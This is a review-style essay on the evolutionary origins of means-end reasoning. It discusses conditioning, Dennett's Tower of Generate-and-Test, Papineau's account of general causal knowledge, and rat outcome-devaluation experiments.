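# Evolutionary accounts of the origin of means-end reasoning

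## What counts as means-end reasoning, and how simpler animals choose actions

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action by combining a current goal with general knowledge of what actions bring about. Someone who wants a jar from a high shelf and drags a chair beneath it reasons in this way, even if she has never stood on that chair before. Animals choose many of their actions by simpler methods, which often produce behaviour that looks just as purposeful. Reasoning is slower and takes more computation, so philosophers, biologists and economists have tried to work out how it arose and when it is an advantage. They often start with the simpler methods and look for situations where those fail.

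### A bird at a rock pool

A hypothetical shorebird feeds at a rock pool where shrimps shelter among loose stones. In the simplest case, its feeding is a fixed reflex triggered by a small shape moving in shallow water. The bird stores only an inherited link between this cue and a pecking movement, and the link cannot change during its life. It pecks even when it is full and a hawk is circling, and even at drifting scraps of weed.

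In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) described inner states and signals that both register a circumstance and prompt one response to it. This report calls them fused states. Her clearest example is a hen's food call, which signals that food is present and brings the chicks to it, without the chicks having to combine a separate belief and desire. She argues that fused states are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because a record of a fact is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with a goal.

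A drive makes the reflex less wasteful. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, whose function is to produce behaviour that secures one kind of outcome. When hunger controls the reflex, the moving shape triggers a peck only if the bird is short of food. Whether the bird pecks can therefore change from hour to hour without any learning, but the response itself is fixed. The philosopher David Papineau holds in *Human Minds* that such a creature already carries information about causes. Its ancestors got food by pecking at such shapes, so the inherited disposition amounts to a record that behaviour B (pecking) in condition C (a moving shape) leads to outcome O (food).

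But the record can affect only the behavior controlled by its own circuit. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appears and the primate has no apples, it does not shake the tree, because only hunger triggers shaking. It has both pieces of information it needs but cannot combine them.

Our bird has a more ordinary problem, because the shrimps are under the stones and its ancestors never turned stones. Suppose it knocks one over by accident, finds a shrimp, and then becomes more likely to turn stones at the pool's edge. This is instrumental conditioning, in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal performs it. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) recounts Edward Thorndike's classic experiments. Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open only by a particular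 movement, such as pressing a lever or pulling a string, and timed their escapes. The cats began by clawing and biting at everything. Over repeated trials, they gradually stopped making useless movements and escaped faster, but Thorndike saw no sign that they understood why the movement worked.

His explanation, the law of effect, is that a good outcome strengthens the link between a situation and an action and then plays no further part. An animal that learns this way has a habit and stores nothing about the outcome. The bird turns stones only because it is at the pool's edge. If it eats a bad shrimp on another beach and falls ill, it will refuse shrimps from then on, but it will keep turning stones at the pool until enough fruitless turns have weakened the link. Blaisdell gives a starker example from 1908, in which rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall after the experimenters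 shortened the alley.

Response-outcome learning avoids this fault. The bird learns that turning stones yields shrimps and probing mud yields worms, so after its illness it leaves the stones alone on its next visit and goes to the mud. Psychologists test for this kind of learning with outcome revaluation. They change how much an animal wants an outcome, then check whether the action that produced it changes at once, without retraining. In a 1981 experiment that Blaisdell describes, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with a mild toxin well away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they were reluctant to press it. In most such experiments, the effect depends on the rat tasting the devalued food again, which kept early investigators from seeing it. Rolls (2025) notes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems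 Are Related* that once an action is thoroughly overlearned through long practice, devaluing the reward no longer affects it.

Response-outcome learning cannot help the bird reach a goal that none of its actions has ever served, such as catching a fish in the deep middle of the pool, out of reach. But the bird may once have watched a storm roll a stone off the lip of another pool, draining the water and stranding the fish. If it now pulls a stone from the lip of this pool to get the fish, it is using means-end reasoning. It has an explicit goal representation, an inner state that stands for an outcome to be achieved and that can change without the bird relearning the actions that reach it. It also has general knowledge, stored information about what an action brings about in given conditions, which can serve more than one goal. On a hot day, the same bird could push a stone into a gap to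 make a deeper bath. The distinction holds even if no real shorebird does either of these things. A bird that reasons this way would still fail when its knowledge is false or incomplete, or when a hawk leaves it no time to think.

### Learning that imitates reasoning

Classical conditioning is the most widespread kind of associative learning. An animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell preceded food, and it comes to respond to the first event as it already responded to the second. Neither event has to result from the animal's own actions. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, illustrates how this differs from instrumental conditioning with an animal that is insensitive to reward. It could still learn that a pressed lever predicts food, but after pressing the lever once by accident, it would have no reason to press it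 again and could only wait for the lever to go down.

Classical and instrumental conditioning also need different mechanisms. Strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together is enough for classical conditioning, but instrumental conditioning needs a way to register an action's results and use them to adjust later behaviour.

Classical conditioning produces new behaviour very easily. When a conditioned dog first approaches at the sound of a bell, neither it nor any ancestor has ever gained food by approaching at a bell. Papineau counts this as a novel action, meaning that the animal performs behaviour B for outcome O in condition C, although B in C has never before brought O to it or its ancestors. He calls an action "strongly novel" if B has never brought them O in any condition, which sounds harder to achieve.

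Yet simple learning can manage that as well, through secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. An animal that always passes a certain landmark on its way to food comes to want to pass the landmark, and will learn other actions that take it there. Similarly, if hunger has given the primate a desire to have apples to hand, and the sight of a predator arouses that same desire, the primate will shake the apple tree when threatened. This chain of two learned dispositions produces what looks like an inference, and Papineau is willing to call it one. So an experimenter who sees an animal do something new still has to ask how it came to do it.

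Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how a system can learn which actions bring the most reward, includes a related distinction between model-free and model-based control. In model-free control, the system stores a value for each action, based on past rewards, and picks the action with the highest value. In model-based control, it predicts the consequences of each action and calculates the action's value when it chooses. Suppose turning a stone yields a shrimp six times in ten, probing the mud yields a worm four times in ten, and either food is worth one unit to a bird. A model-free bird keeps two running averages, 0.6 for stones and 0.4 for mud. A model-based bird stores the probabilities separately from the current worth of each food and multiplies them when it chooses. If illness lowers the worth of a shrimp to minus one, the model-based values become minus 0.6 for stones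 and 0.4 for mud, so the bird probes the mud. The model-free averages don't change until the bird has turned more stones and experienced the bad results.

That flexibility requires a lot of computation. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe model-based control as a search through a tree of possible states and actions. Such trees grow quickly. With four options at each step, there are 1,024 possible five-step plans. Researchers commonly pair model-free control with habit and model-based control with goal-directed action, but the pairing is loose. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* points out that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of past outcomes, whereas a habit in the strict sense is insensitive to outcomes. Still, neither responds to a change in what the animal wants until the animal has had new experience. Model-based control is the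 closest thing to means-end reasoning in this theory, though a model of one maze is much narrower than general knowledge.

Evidence that rats have such models is older than the theory. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze of linked T-junctions (also reviewed by Blaisdell). One group found food at the end of the maze on every trial and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another found nothing for ten trials and then food on the eleventh. From the twelfth trial on, it did as well as the group that had always had food. The rats must have learned the layout without reward, which contradicts the law of effect. Rats at a junction also hesitate and look back and forth between the alleys. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that do this more are better learners, and the looking fades with practice, as one would expect if the animals were at first trying out the routes in their heads.

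### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) described a Tower of Generate-and-Test, in which each floor has a way of producing candidates and a way of testing them. The central step in the tower is trying things out in the head.

- For Darwinian creatures the candidates are whole organisms with fixed designs, and the test is survival.
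- Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, produce a variety of actions, try them in the world one by one, and repeat whichever happens to bring reward.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test possible actions internally first and perform only those that pass.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, stock that internal test with tools made by others, above all words, and so profit from discoveries they never made themselves.

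The bird with a fixed reflex is Darwinian and the bird with a habit is Skinnerian. The one that drains the pool is Popperian.

Conditioning helps an animal only if it survives its early errors. The third floor adds an internal test that can reject a fatal action before the animal tries it, which in Popper's words "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". For example, if each untried action carries a 5 per cent risk of death, an animal that tries twenty of them has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving. A test that rejects nine in ten of the fatal options raises that chance to about 90 per cent. But the test requires brain tissue and time, and it wrongly rejects some good options.

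Dennett insists that the inner environment must hold a great deal of information about the outer one, or its selections will be no better than chance. Whether an animal needs so much information depends on how predictable its world is. In a predictable world, natural selection can equip an animal with narrow routines, each with just enough information for its own job. He calls this the "need to know" principle, after spies, and illustrates it with beavers, which will plaster mud over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. Where obstacles are varied and hard to foresee, he expects the opposite design to do better, like a commando team in which every member knows the whole plan and can improvise.

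Dennett did not intend the tower as a detailed natural history. His *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) calls the four creatures caricatures and concedes that he had said too little about how one kind could have evolved into the next. He now places intermediate creatures between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. These creatures have quick feelings of attraction or disgust that rank the options before they act. A rat that falls ill after a meal can learn from that single episode to avoid the food, through a learning mechanism closely tied to smell. Dennett regards this as a simple substitute for a real model of the world, and easy to fool.

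The concession weakens the selective argument more than he admits. Any filter that catches nine in ten fatal options gives the same survival benefit, whether it works by foresight or by disgust. The benefit of avoiding bad trials therefore explains why an animal would have some filter. To explain why a lineage evolved reasoning in particular, we must also explain why simpler filters were inadequate.

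### Three questions to keep apart

Writers on this subject often run together what the ability is, which animals have it, and what conditions make it worth its cost.

How means-end reasoning is defined can settle whether an animal has it before anyone runs an experiment. Godfrey-Smith complains that Dennett sometimes calls an animal Popperian so long as some information from its surroundings filters which new behaviours it tries. By that standard, classical conditioning is enough, and fish qualify. Godfrey-Smith instead requires an internal test that assesses the consequences of an action. It is unclear whether any nonhuman animal meets this standard, although some mammals and birds might. His standard is better for identifying means-end reasoning, because a filter that ignores consequences cannot connect an action to a goal.

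Experiments have to settle which animals are capable of means-end reasoning. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, proposed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, while humans can learn a new means by watching. One good experiment on one species could refute this proposal without changing the definition of means-end reasoning.

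Whether means-end reasoning is worth the resources it requires is a question for evolutionary theory. Dennett's contrast between predictable and unpredictable worlds partly answers it, and could be correct even if humans were the only living animals that had ever met the conditions for such reasoning. Conversely, proof that a species of bird reasons about means and ends would not explain why its close relatives manage without doing so.

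## Papineau's account: general knowledge that can serve any goal

David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with his thoughts on waking one morning. He needs a haircut, and if he doesn't get one first thing, he won't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk about philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The underground will be crowded, but it is a nice day and the walk takes only twenty minutes, so he should put on the right shoes now. His choice of shoes depends on facts about barbers, trains and the weather. His account is about what a mind needs to choose this way, and what simpler minds lack.

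### The missing module

The question occurred to Papineau while he was thinking about Evolutionary Psychology. In *Human Minds*, he capitalises the term to refer specifically to the school of Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. This school compares the mind to a Swiss Army knife whose blades are modules, each with one job, such as recognising faces, choosing mates or detecting cheats. Its members often write of people and animals "deciding" what to do based on their modules' outputs, but they don't explain what does the deciding. They distrust the obvious candidate, a non-modular part of the brain that mediates between the senses and behaviour, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the central system. Papineau thinks they may be right to distrust it, but that they then need to offer an alternative.

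Papineau is asking how information from different modules can combine in the choice of a single action, not how the brain selects which module to switch on, since its wiring could do that. One module may contain the information that the man by the river is a known thief, and another that the light is fading, and whether to cross now depends on both. Papineau says he is in effect asking for one more module, for means-end reasoning.

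In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes how such a module might work. It starts from the animal's strongest desire and searches for a belief that some event Q would satisfy that desire. If Q is something the animal can do here and now, the animal does it. If not, the module works backwards, searching for beliefs about what would bring about Q. After a set number of steps, it stops and moves on to the next strongest desire.

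Suppose a primate wants a predator gone. It believes that throwing apples drives predators off, but it has no apples. It also believes that shaking the tree brings down apples, and it can do that, so it shakes the tree. The search through its beliefs took two steps, and nothing in the procedure was specific to apples. Carruthers thinks each of the procedure's component tasks is computationally manageable, though not trivial. But the procedure works only if the primate stores its causal beliefs in a form it can search, and Papineau's simple creatures don't.

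Arlo Costa, in *The Roots of Reason*, a review of Papineau's book of the same name, calls Evolutionary Psychology a questionable source of insight into the mind, but allows that Papineau's evolutionary arguments may not need much of it. The complaint about modules does not depend on Evolutionary Psychology, because even if the human mind turns out not to be modular, some animals do seem to rely on separate special-purpose circuits, and we would still want to know how any lineage got beyond them.

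### Creatures and their rules

Across several papers, Papineau builds up a mind by adding one device at a time. In the table below, B is a behaviour; C, S and T are conditions; O is an outcome the animal needs; and P is something that regularly comes before O.

| Device added | Rule for action | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed link | In C, do B | A response that worked for the animal's ancestors |
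| Drive | In C, do B if the drive for O is active | The same response, but only when the animal needs O |
| Instrumental learning | If B in C has brought O, do B in C when the drive for O is active | A response that has worked for the animal itself |
| Classical association | If T has followed S, respond to S as to T | An old response in a new condition |
| Acquired desire | If P has come before O, want P too, and do whatever has brought P | An old response for a new outcome |
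| Means-end reasoning | Find a B that general knowledge connects to the current goal, and do it | Any response, for any goal to which the knowledge connects it |

Dennett's tower has a single floor for all creatures that learn by conditioning, but Papineau separates the kinds of learning because they differ in how far they let an animal depart from what has worked before.

The rows are not a historical sequence. Godfrey-Smith warns against imagining cognitive evolution as a line, because evolution branches and is full of gradual shifts, though he allows that there may be a few important inventions that fall into a natural order. Part of Papineau's order is logically necessary, because an animal can't come to want the things that precede a reward unless it already finds something rewarding. But an animal could form classical associations without being able to learn from the results of its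 own actions, so those two rows could change places. The largest gap is between the last two rows.

### How a disposition can carry information

Papineau treats a tendency to shake trees as a record of cause and effect, even though it doesn't look like a belief about anything. His reason comes from teleosemantics, the theory that the content of a mental state depends on its biological function.

A primate might shake apple trees when it is hungry because shaking them got its ancestors food. The function of its hunger is to produce behaviour that gets food, so the hunger represents food. The function of its disposition to shake apple trees is to serve the hunger. It can do this only if shaking apple trees brings down food, so that condition is what the disposition represents. In an orchard of plastic apples, the disposition would be wrong in the same way as a false belief.

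One might object that this is only know-how, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Papineau replies that a disposition must have some physical basis, since an animal that has it must differ physically from one that lacks it. When the primate is hungry and sees an apple tree, this physical structure interacts with its hunger and perception to make it shake the tree. A sentence in the head, such as "shaking apple trees brings food", would play the same part in practical reasoning. He sees no reason to deny that the physical structure has the same content merely because it doesn't resemble a sentence.

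Papineau (2003) qualified this claim in *Ratio*, arguing that states simpler than beliefs and desires have content only relative to a biological system, so the same state can have different contents in different systems. A signal from a frog's eye might mean "food" in the feeding system and "small dark moving thing" in the visual system. In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes went further and rejected the whole contrast between animals that merely respond and animals that know things. They thought it was unclear and distracted from finding out which abilities each animal has.

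If content requires so little, animals have a great deal of it. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, points out that a visual system that turns patterns of light into edges relies on the general fact that such patterns nearly always come from edges. Someone climbing a hill uses her leg muscles in a way that relies on a general fact about how high a given effort will carry her. But none of this is general knowledge in the sense that matters for means-end reasoning, because each fact serves only one job, and an animal can have thousands of them without any way to combine two.

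### The apple tree and the predator

The primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples when threatened has two separate dispositions. Papineau says that if a predator appears when the primate has no apple, it won't shake a tree, because only hunger triggers shaking. To find the solution, the primate would also have to connect what shaking produces with what throwing requires. "Shaking brings apples" describes what the whole disposition to shake is for, but no separate part of that disposition stands for apples, so nothing in it can be matched with the missing apple.

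Natural selection can fill this particular gap. If a mutation made some apple-throwing ancestors shake trees when they saw a predator, more of them would have survived and the mutation would have spread. But their descendants would then have a third disposition, as isolated as the other two. If apples could also distract a rival or lure a pig away from the young, the primate would need a fourth and a fifth. Each could evolve only after enough ancestors had been in the situation and happened to do the right thing.

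Instrumental learning is faster but gives the same kind of result. To acquire the third disposition, the primate has to shake a tree by chance while a predator is near, get an apple, throw it and survive. The disposition then comes from the primate's own past instead of its ancestors', but the primate is no closer to the fourth.

The primate could get around this problem if both hunger and predators aroused a desire for apples. It could acquire this desire through secondary reinforcement, but Papineau adds in a footnote that natural selection could also produce it. The primate might inherit a desire for apples when threatened, because of its ancestors' encounters with predators, and a tendency to shake trees whenever it wants apples, because of its ancestors' hunger. It would then shake a tree the first time it met a predator, even though none of its ancestors had done so.

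This makes the example less decisive. Separate dispositions can combine if a shared desire connects them, so the animal is limited by how many such desires it has. A primate that wants apples can combine any dispositions connected by that desire. If solving its problem requires a long stick or a wet stone, it must want those too, and it can learn to want something only if that thing has come before a reward. With general knowledge, the primate can link two actions through any outcome it knows how to produce, even one that has never been of value to it.

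### Two grades of novelty

Papineau's first hypothesis about what sets humans apart was that other animals never perform novel actions. He soon refuted it himself with Pavlov's dog, whose behaviour he sets out as an inference:

1. Bells are followed by food. (All S are T.)
2. Approaching food leads to eating. (B in T leads to O.)
3. So approaching when the bell sounds leads to eating. (B in S leads to O.)

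The dog has the first premise in the form of a learned association between two perceptions, and the second in the form of a disposition to approach food when hungry. Together they produce a new disposition to approach when the bell rings. Almost all animals can learn such associations, so almost all are capable of novel action in this weak sense.

The association only extends an old pairing of action and outcome to a new condition, since approaching had always led to eating. Papineau therefore turned to strongly novel actions, which had never been paired with the outcome in any condition. Acquired desires provided a counterexample to that version too. Rats that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson had trained when hungry later pulled a chain to quench their thirst, although chain-pulling had never done that for them or their ancestors. Papineau then considered the idea that only humans can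 learn what an action achieves by watching others, but gave it up because of experiments on quail.

These retreats weaken an earlier claim. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau had defined means-end reasoning as a mechanism that combines different items of general information to select behaviour. Such a mechanism, he said, would allow an animal to infer that an action will bring a result in circumstances where it never has before. But this is only the weaker grade of novelty, which the dog shows when it responds to the bell. The definition may still stand, but an observer can't use either grade of novelty as a sign that an animal meets it.

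Novelty also depends on an animal's past, which the observer often doesn't know. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, describe a rhesus monkey, 84J, the only member of a troop of about a thousand that can open the local coconuts. It carries them to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and throws them down with a distinctive toss. By Papineau's definitions, only the first successful toss could have been novel. If that one was an accident, ordinary instrumental learning may explain all the later ones, even though they look planned.

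### One tree, two motives

Papineau has another test, based on how an animal uses a representation rather than on what the animal has done before. He proposed it in a discussion of the philosopher Kim Sterelny's 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. Sterelny contrasts fused states with "decoupled representations", which resemble beliefs in that they can help to guide many behaviours rather than just one. He judges how decoupled a representation is by the range of responses it can prompt. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle, for example, may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert.

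But the monkey may simply perceive more finely than that description suggests, with separate states for an eagle about to strike, one at middle distance and one far away, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny discusses this objection in a footnote and answers that the representation of the eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, accepts the answer but prefers to count a state as belief-like if it leads to different behaviour in combination with different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Its perception of the tree isn't directed at any particular result, and can serve whichever motive is active. Finer perception can't explain the difference in behaviour, because the tree may look exactly the same on both occasions.

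The observer still has to check that the animal is using a single representation. It might respond to the shadow when hot and to the fruit when hungry, without putting them together as a tree. Frogs seem to work in roughly this way. They use separate visual information to attack prey, steer round obstacles and jump away from looming threats. Lesions in the frog's visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without disrupting the others.

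Habits fail the test as well. A rat that presses a lever at the sound of a bell purely out of habit will press it whatever the rat wants at the time. Response-outcome learning passes, because a rat could learn to press a lever at the bell when hungry and pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty. Sterelny had conjectured that truly decoupled representations might have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. By Papineau's test, they should be much more widespread, at least if many mammals can do response-outcome learning.

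The information that passes so easily, however, is about current circumstances, such as that a tree is nearby or that a bell has rung. A perception of this kind is a temporary change in the senses, and several motives can draw on it. By contrast, a rat's causal knowledge that pressing a lever brings food probably consists in its tendency to press the lever when hungry, so it can't guide any other behaviour. Even rats that can tell whether food really depends on the lever have shown this only by pressing it. Papineau suspects that most animals store most of their causal knowledge as dispositions to behave, and that this might help to explain why nonhuman primates are so poor at understanding simple mechanisms. He thinks the change that most needs explaining is from causal knowledge stored in this way to explicit causal knowledge, which an animal could combine freely.

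His test can be extended to look for that change. A primate with only the disposition will shake the tree when hungry, but one that knows shaking brings down apples should also keep still when its infant is asleep underneath. The same fact would lead to opposite behaviour, depending on what the primate wants. An experimenter would have to make sure that the primate had never dropped fruit on an infant, since one bad experience could have taught it to keep still.

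### By-product or adaptation

Humans clearly have some general knowledge of this kind. Nobody could have learned by trial and error that a rocket of a certain design would reach the moon before one had gone there. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau considers two extreme views of how we came by the ability. It might be a complex faculty that evolved by natural selection for this purpose, or it might, like arithmetic or music, be a by-product of other abilities. People who were good at arithmetic may have had more children, but there has probably been too little time for selection to favour genes for it, and our other abilities are enough to explain how we do arithmetic.

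Papineau rejects the idea that reasoning is purely a by-product, because reasoning has to affect behaviour. In a creature that can't reason, actions depend on links from perceptions and needs to behaviour, and only genes or conditioning can create those links. Someone who decides to post a letter at the next postbox she sees has created such a link just by thinking. Papineau finds it hard to believe that a cultural innovation could have enabled thought to alter the biological systems that direct action. He concludes that selection must have favoured at least some genetic change that allowed decisions to alter these links. The rest of the ability to reason could still have come from elsewhere. For instance, language might have evolved first, and a small genetic change might then have let linguistic processing influence action.

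This argument is weaker than it looks. Conditioning already alters the links between perception and action, so the machinery for changing them is older than reasoning. If imagining a reward is a little like receiving one, then imagining an action followed by its reward might strengthen the tendency to perform it, without any new route from thought to behaviour. Papineau himself suggests something similar in *Human Minds*, where imagined success works through empathy and instrumental conditioning. The postbox case is harder to explain this way, since the decision takes effect at once and one faint imagined reward is unlikely to change a disposition much. Still, the ability to reset dispositions might have evolved for some other purpose and only later been used for reasoning.

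Understanding other minds is a poor candidate for the ability that came first. On one theory, people predict others by applying general principles about what beliefs and desires lead to, which is already reasoning with general knowledge. On the rival theory, they imitate the other person's decision by running their own decision-making without acting on it, so they must already have had that decision-making. Language is a better candidate because it could have begun with particular reports and extended to general claims later, as its users became able to act on them. General claims would be of little use to listeners who couldn't reason with them, but a particular report, such as that a tiger is coming, helps even a creature that acts only on dispositions.

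Papineau has no firm objection to that story, but he is struck by the gulf between creatures with only dispositions and creatures that can discuss general facts. He finds it plausible that some simple kind of reasoning, perhaps about space, came before human language. Rats can find their way through a simple maze by combining information about where different movements would take them. This meets his definition of means-end reasoning, which doesn't require the reasoner to handle every subject. An animal can use the same map whether it is hungry, thirsty or afraid, so spatial reasoning also seems to pass his test of motives. Evolution might later have extended this ability to other subjects, and Papineau thinks it suggestive that people often represent intellectual problems in geometrical terms.

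### An addition to the older systems

However reasoning arose, Papineau thinks it adjusts existing dispositions rather than replacing them as the way behaviour is controlled. In *Human Minds*, he argues that each new development in evolution has to modify existing systems and bring some immediate advantage. Under those conditions, a completely separate way of controlling behaviour would be much harder to build than a new way of adjusting dispositions that already work.

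*The Evolution of Knowledge* describes a means-end system that sits beside the older architecture, whose fast special-purpose processes still produce most behaviour. Someone walking to Camden Town, for example, doesn't have to reason about where to put each foot. Occasionally, when the stakes are high and there is time to think, the means-end system identifies the best course of action and sets up a new link between a cue and that action, so that the older processes will perform it when the cue appears.

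Papineau supports this picture with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after one has measured them. Someone who has to point quickly to the longer line will follow the illusion, but someone with a large bet on the answer will rely on the measurement. Papineau says the same of certain errors in judging probability. Many people who read a description of Linda, a left-wing sociology graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, yet the wrong answer still appeals even to people who understand why. In his view, the older processes keep producing their own answers alongside those reached by deliberation.

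Arlo Costa calls Papineau's solution ingenious but sketchy in many crucial respects. He also doubts that every supposed error is an illusion, since some choices that break the standard axioms of rationality may reveal faults in the axioms. Perceptual illusions give good evidence that an older process can persist alongside a newer one and conflict with it. But they don't show how a decision sets a new link, and the argument against a pure by-product depends on that. In discussing Sterelny, Papineau still listed the relation between the new inferential abilities and the older forms of control among the things we need to understand.

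### What selection could have favoured

Papineau mostly describes what an animal with general knowledge could do that other animals can't. He also argues that this ability required some genetic change, but he says much less about why the benefits of the change outweighed its disadvantages. People now use the ability when the stakes are high and they have plenty of time, but an animal in those conditions might do well enough with habits.

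His reticence is partly deliberate. Papineau complains that stories about what favoured human intelligence over the last five million years have little to constrain them beyond a few scraps of fossil tooth and bone. He would rather establish what animal minds were like before that, because selection must have been able to add every distinctively human ability to them step by step. This is sensible advice, but following it can only narrow down the possible evolutionary routes, not explain why a lineage took one of them.

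The apple tree suggests a possible selection pressure. Selection and conditioning both build dispositions one at a time, each for a situation that has come up before. General knowledge should therefore be most useful where an animal faces many different problems, each too rare to produce a disposition of its own. Suppose there are 200 such problems, that one primate in a thousand meets any given one during its life, and that an unprepared primate loses 5 per cent of its offspring as a result. A disposition that solved one of the problems would raise the average number of offspring by only 0.005 per cent, and in a population of a few thousand, chance would outweigh so small an advantage. A reasoning system that solved all 200 would raise the average by 1 per cent, which is enough for selection to favour it. But if the system's food needs, delays and mistakes lowered the average by more than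 that, selection would still work against it.

Papineau makes no such calculation, and these figures are only an illustration. To turn his account into an explanation, we would need to know how often animals meet problems that none of their dispositions fit, and how many of those problems simpler learning would solve. He also leaves open whether explicit causal knowledge arose in several animal lineages or only in recent hominids. If it arose in several, the conditions that favour it must be fairly common. If only hominids have it, either those conditions or the necessary genetic changes are rare.

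## Rats and quail: experiments on novel action

Much of the evidence on what other animals know about causes comes from outcome revaluation tests on rats working for food. A rat that passes must have stored something about the outcome, but psychologists and philosophers still disagree about how the rat stores this and whether it could use the information for anything else.

### Spoiling the reward

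Adams and Dickinson turned rats against the food that a lever had delivered, a design that avoided a weakness in earlier experiments. In 1949, for example, Tolman and Gleitman let rats find equal amounts of food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, one dark and one lit, and then gave them electric shocks in a separate dark room. Back in the maze, the rats headed for the lit end, as though they remembered where each arm led. But Blaisdell points out that experiments like this changed the outcome itself, in this case from food to food with a risk of shock, and a new outcome might simply train a new habit.

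Adams and Dickinson changed only how much the rats liked the food. The rats fell ill away from the lever, so they could not have connected the lever or its surroundings with sickness. They also pressed the lever less as soon as they returned to it, before further experience could have weakened a habit.

Illness might still have reduced the rats' interest in working for any food. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla tested this possibility by teaching each rat two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for sugar solution and pulling a chain for pellets. When they then paired one of the rewards with a mild toxin, the rat cut back on the action that had earned that reward but not on the other.

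Balleine and Dickinson found the same pattern in 1998 without making any animal ill. Their rats pressed one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then had an hour to consume as much as they liked of one of the solutions. In the test, neither lever delivered anything, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. They pressed the lever that had delivered that solution less than the other lever. The two levers differed only in their position and in the flavour each had delivered, so a habit can't explain the difference in pressing.

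In *Can Rats Reason?* (2015), Savanah objects that such effects are too weak to be signs of reasoning. A rat that had worked out that a lever brings a sickening drink should stop pressing it altogether, but rats usually just press less. This would be a good objection if a rat's behaviour had to be all reasoning or all habit, but a rat that presses partly out of habit should press less without stopping. Savanah allows that reasoning and habit may coexist in rats, as they do in people. A partial drop is therefore evidence that some of the pressing depended on the outcome.

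### Thirsty rats and a chain

In all these experiments, the rat only does less of something it has already done for the same goal. Dickinson and Dawson (1988, 1989) tested whether rats would use an old action for a new goal. As Papineau describes the experiment, they trained rats that were hungry but not thirsty to press a lever for dry food pellets and pull a chain for a sucrose solution. Both rewards satisfied hunger, but only the sucrose would have satisfied thirst. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and put them back in the apparatus.

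The thirsty rats favoured the chain only if they had previously drunk the sucrose while thirsty, though they could have done so in a place quite unlike the apparatus. Psychologists call this incentive learning. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a certain state of need by consuming it in that state.

Hunger works the same way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for one of two foods that were new to them. He then made some rats hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten one of the foods while hungry adjusted their pressing to its new value. Incentive learning also explains why a rat that has been ill usually has to taste the food again before it presses less.

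A rat could represent its goal and still need this extra experience, even though a thirsty person who knew that a chain delivered a liquid would pull it without sampling the liquid first. The rat has to learn both what the chain delivers and what sucrose does for thirst, and rats that had only drunk sucrose when hungry had had no chance to learn the second.

Once they do learn it, their behaviour is hard to explain without a goal representation. When a rat drinks sucrose in another cage, it touches neither the chain nor the lever. If chain-pulling were a habit, the drink would not affect how much the rat pulls. Sucrose is the only thing the two episodes have in common, so the rat must have an inner state that stands for sucrose and is connected to chain-pulling. The value of this state must also be able to change without retraining on the chain. The state therefore fits the definition of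 an explicit goal representation, although the rat has to discover its goal's value by tasting and can't work it out by reasoning.

### Two explanations of the same inference

Dickinson concluded that rats are capable of genuine cognition. In his view, the rat learned in training that pulling the chain brings sucrose, and learned later that sucrose quenches thirst. From these it inferred that it should pull the chain. He thought this inference required something like sentences in the head, which the rat could combine according to their content.

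Papineau agrees that the rat makes this inference, but thinks that it could do so with dispositions alone. His explanation has to overcome a difficulty. During training, sucrose and pellets satisfied hunger equally well, so it is not obvious why the rat should have become disposed to pull the chain for sucrose in particular, rather than for food in general. He appeals to secondary reinforcement:

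1. In training, sucrose regularly comes before the relief of hunger, so the rat acquires a desire for sucrose as such.
2. Getting sucrose satisfies this new desire. That reinforces chain-pulling, and the rat becomes disposed to pull the chain whenever it wants sucrose.
3. When the rat later drinks sucrose while thirsty, it associates sucrose with the relief of thirst. From then on, thirst arouses its desire for sucrose.
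4. Back in the apparatus, thirst arouses the desire for sucrose, and the desire for sucrose makes the rat pull the chain.

The action is strongly novel on either account. Both accounts also predict that the rat must first drink sucrose while thirsty. For Dickinson, the drink supplies a missing premise, and for Papineau, a missing link between thirst and a desire. The devaluation results don't distinguish between the accounts either. A rat that has been ill after drinking sucrose would lose its desire for sucrose but keep its desire for pellets, so it would give up only the action that brought sucrose.

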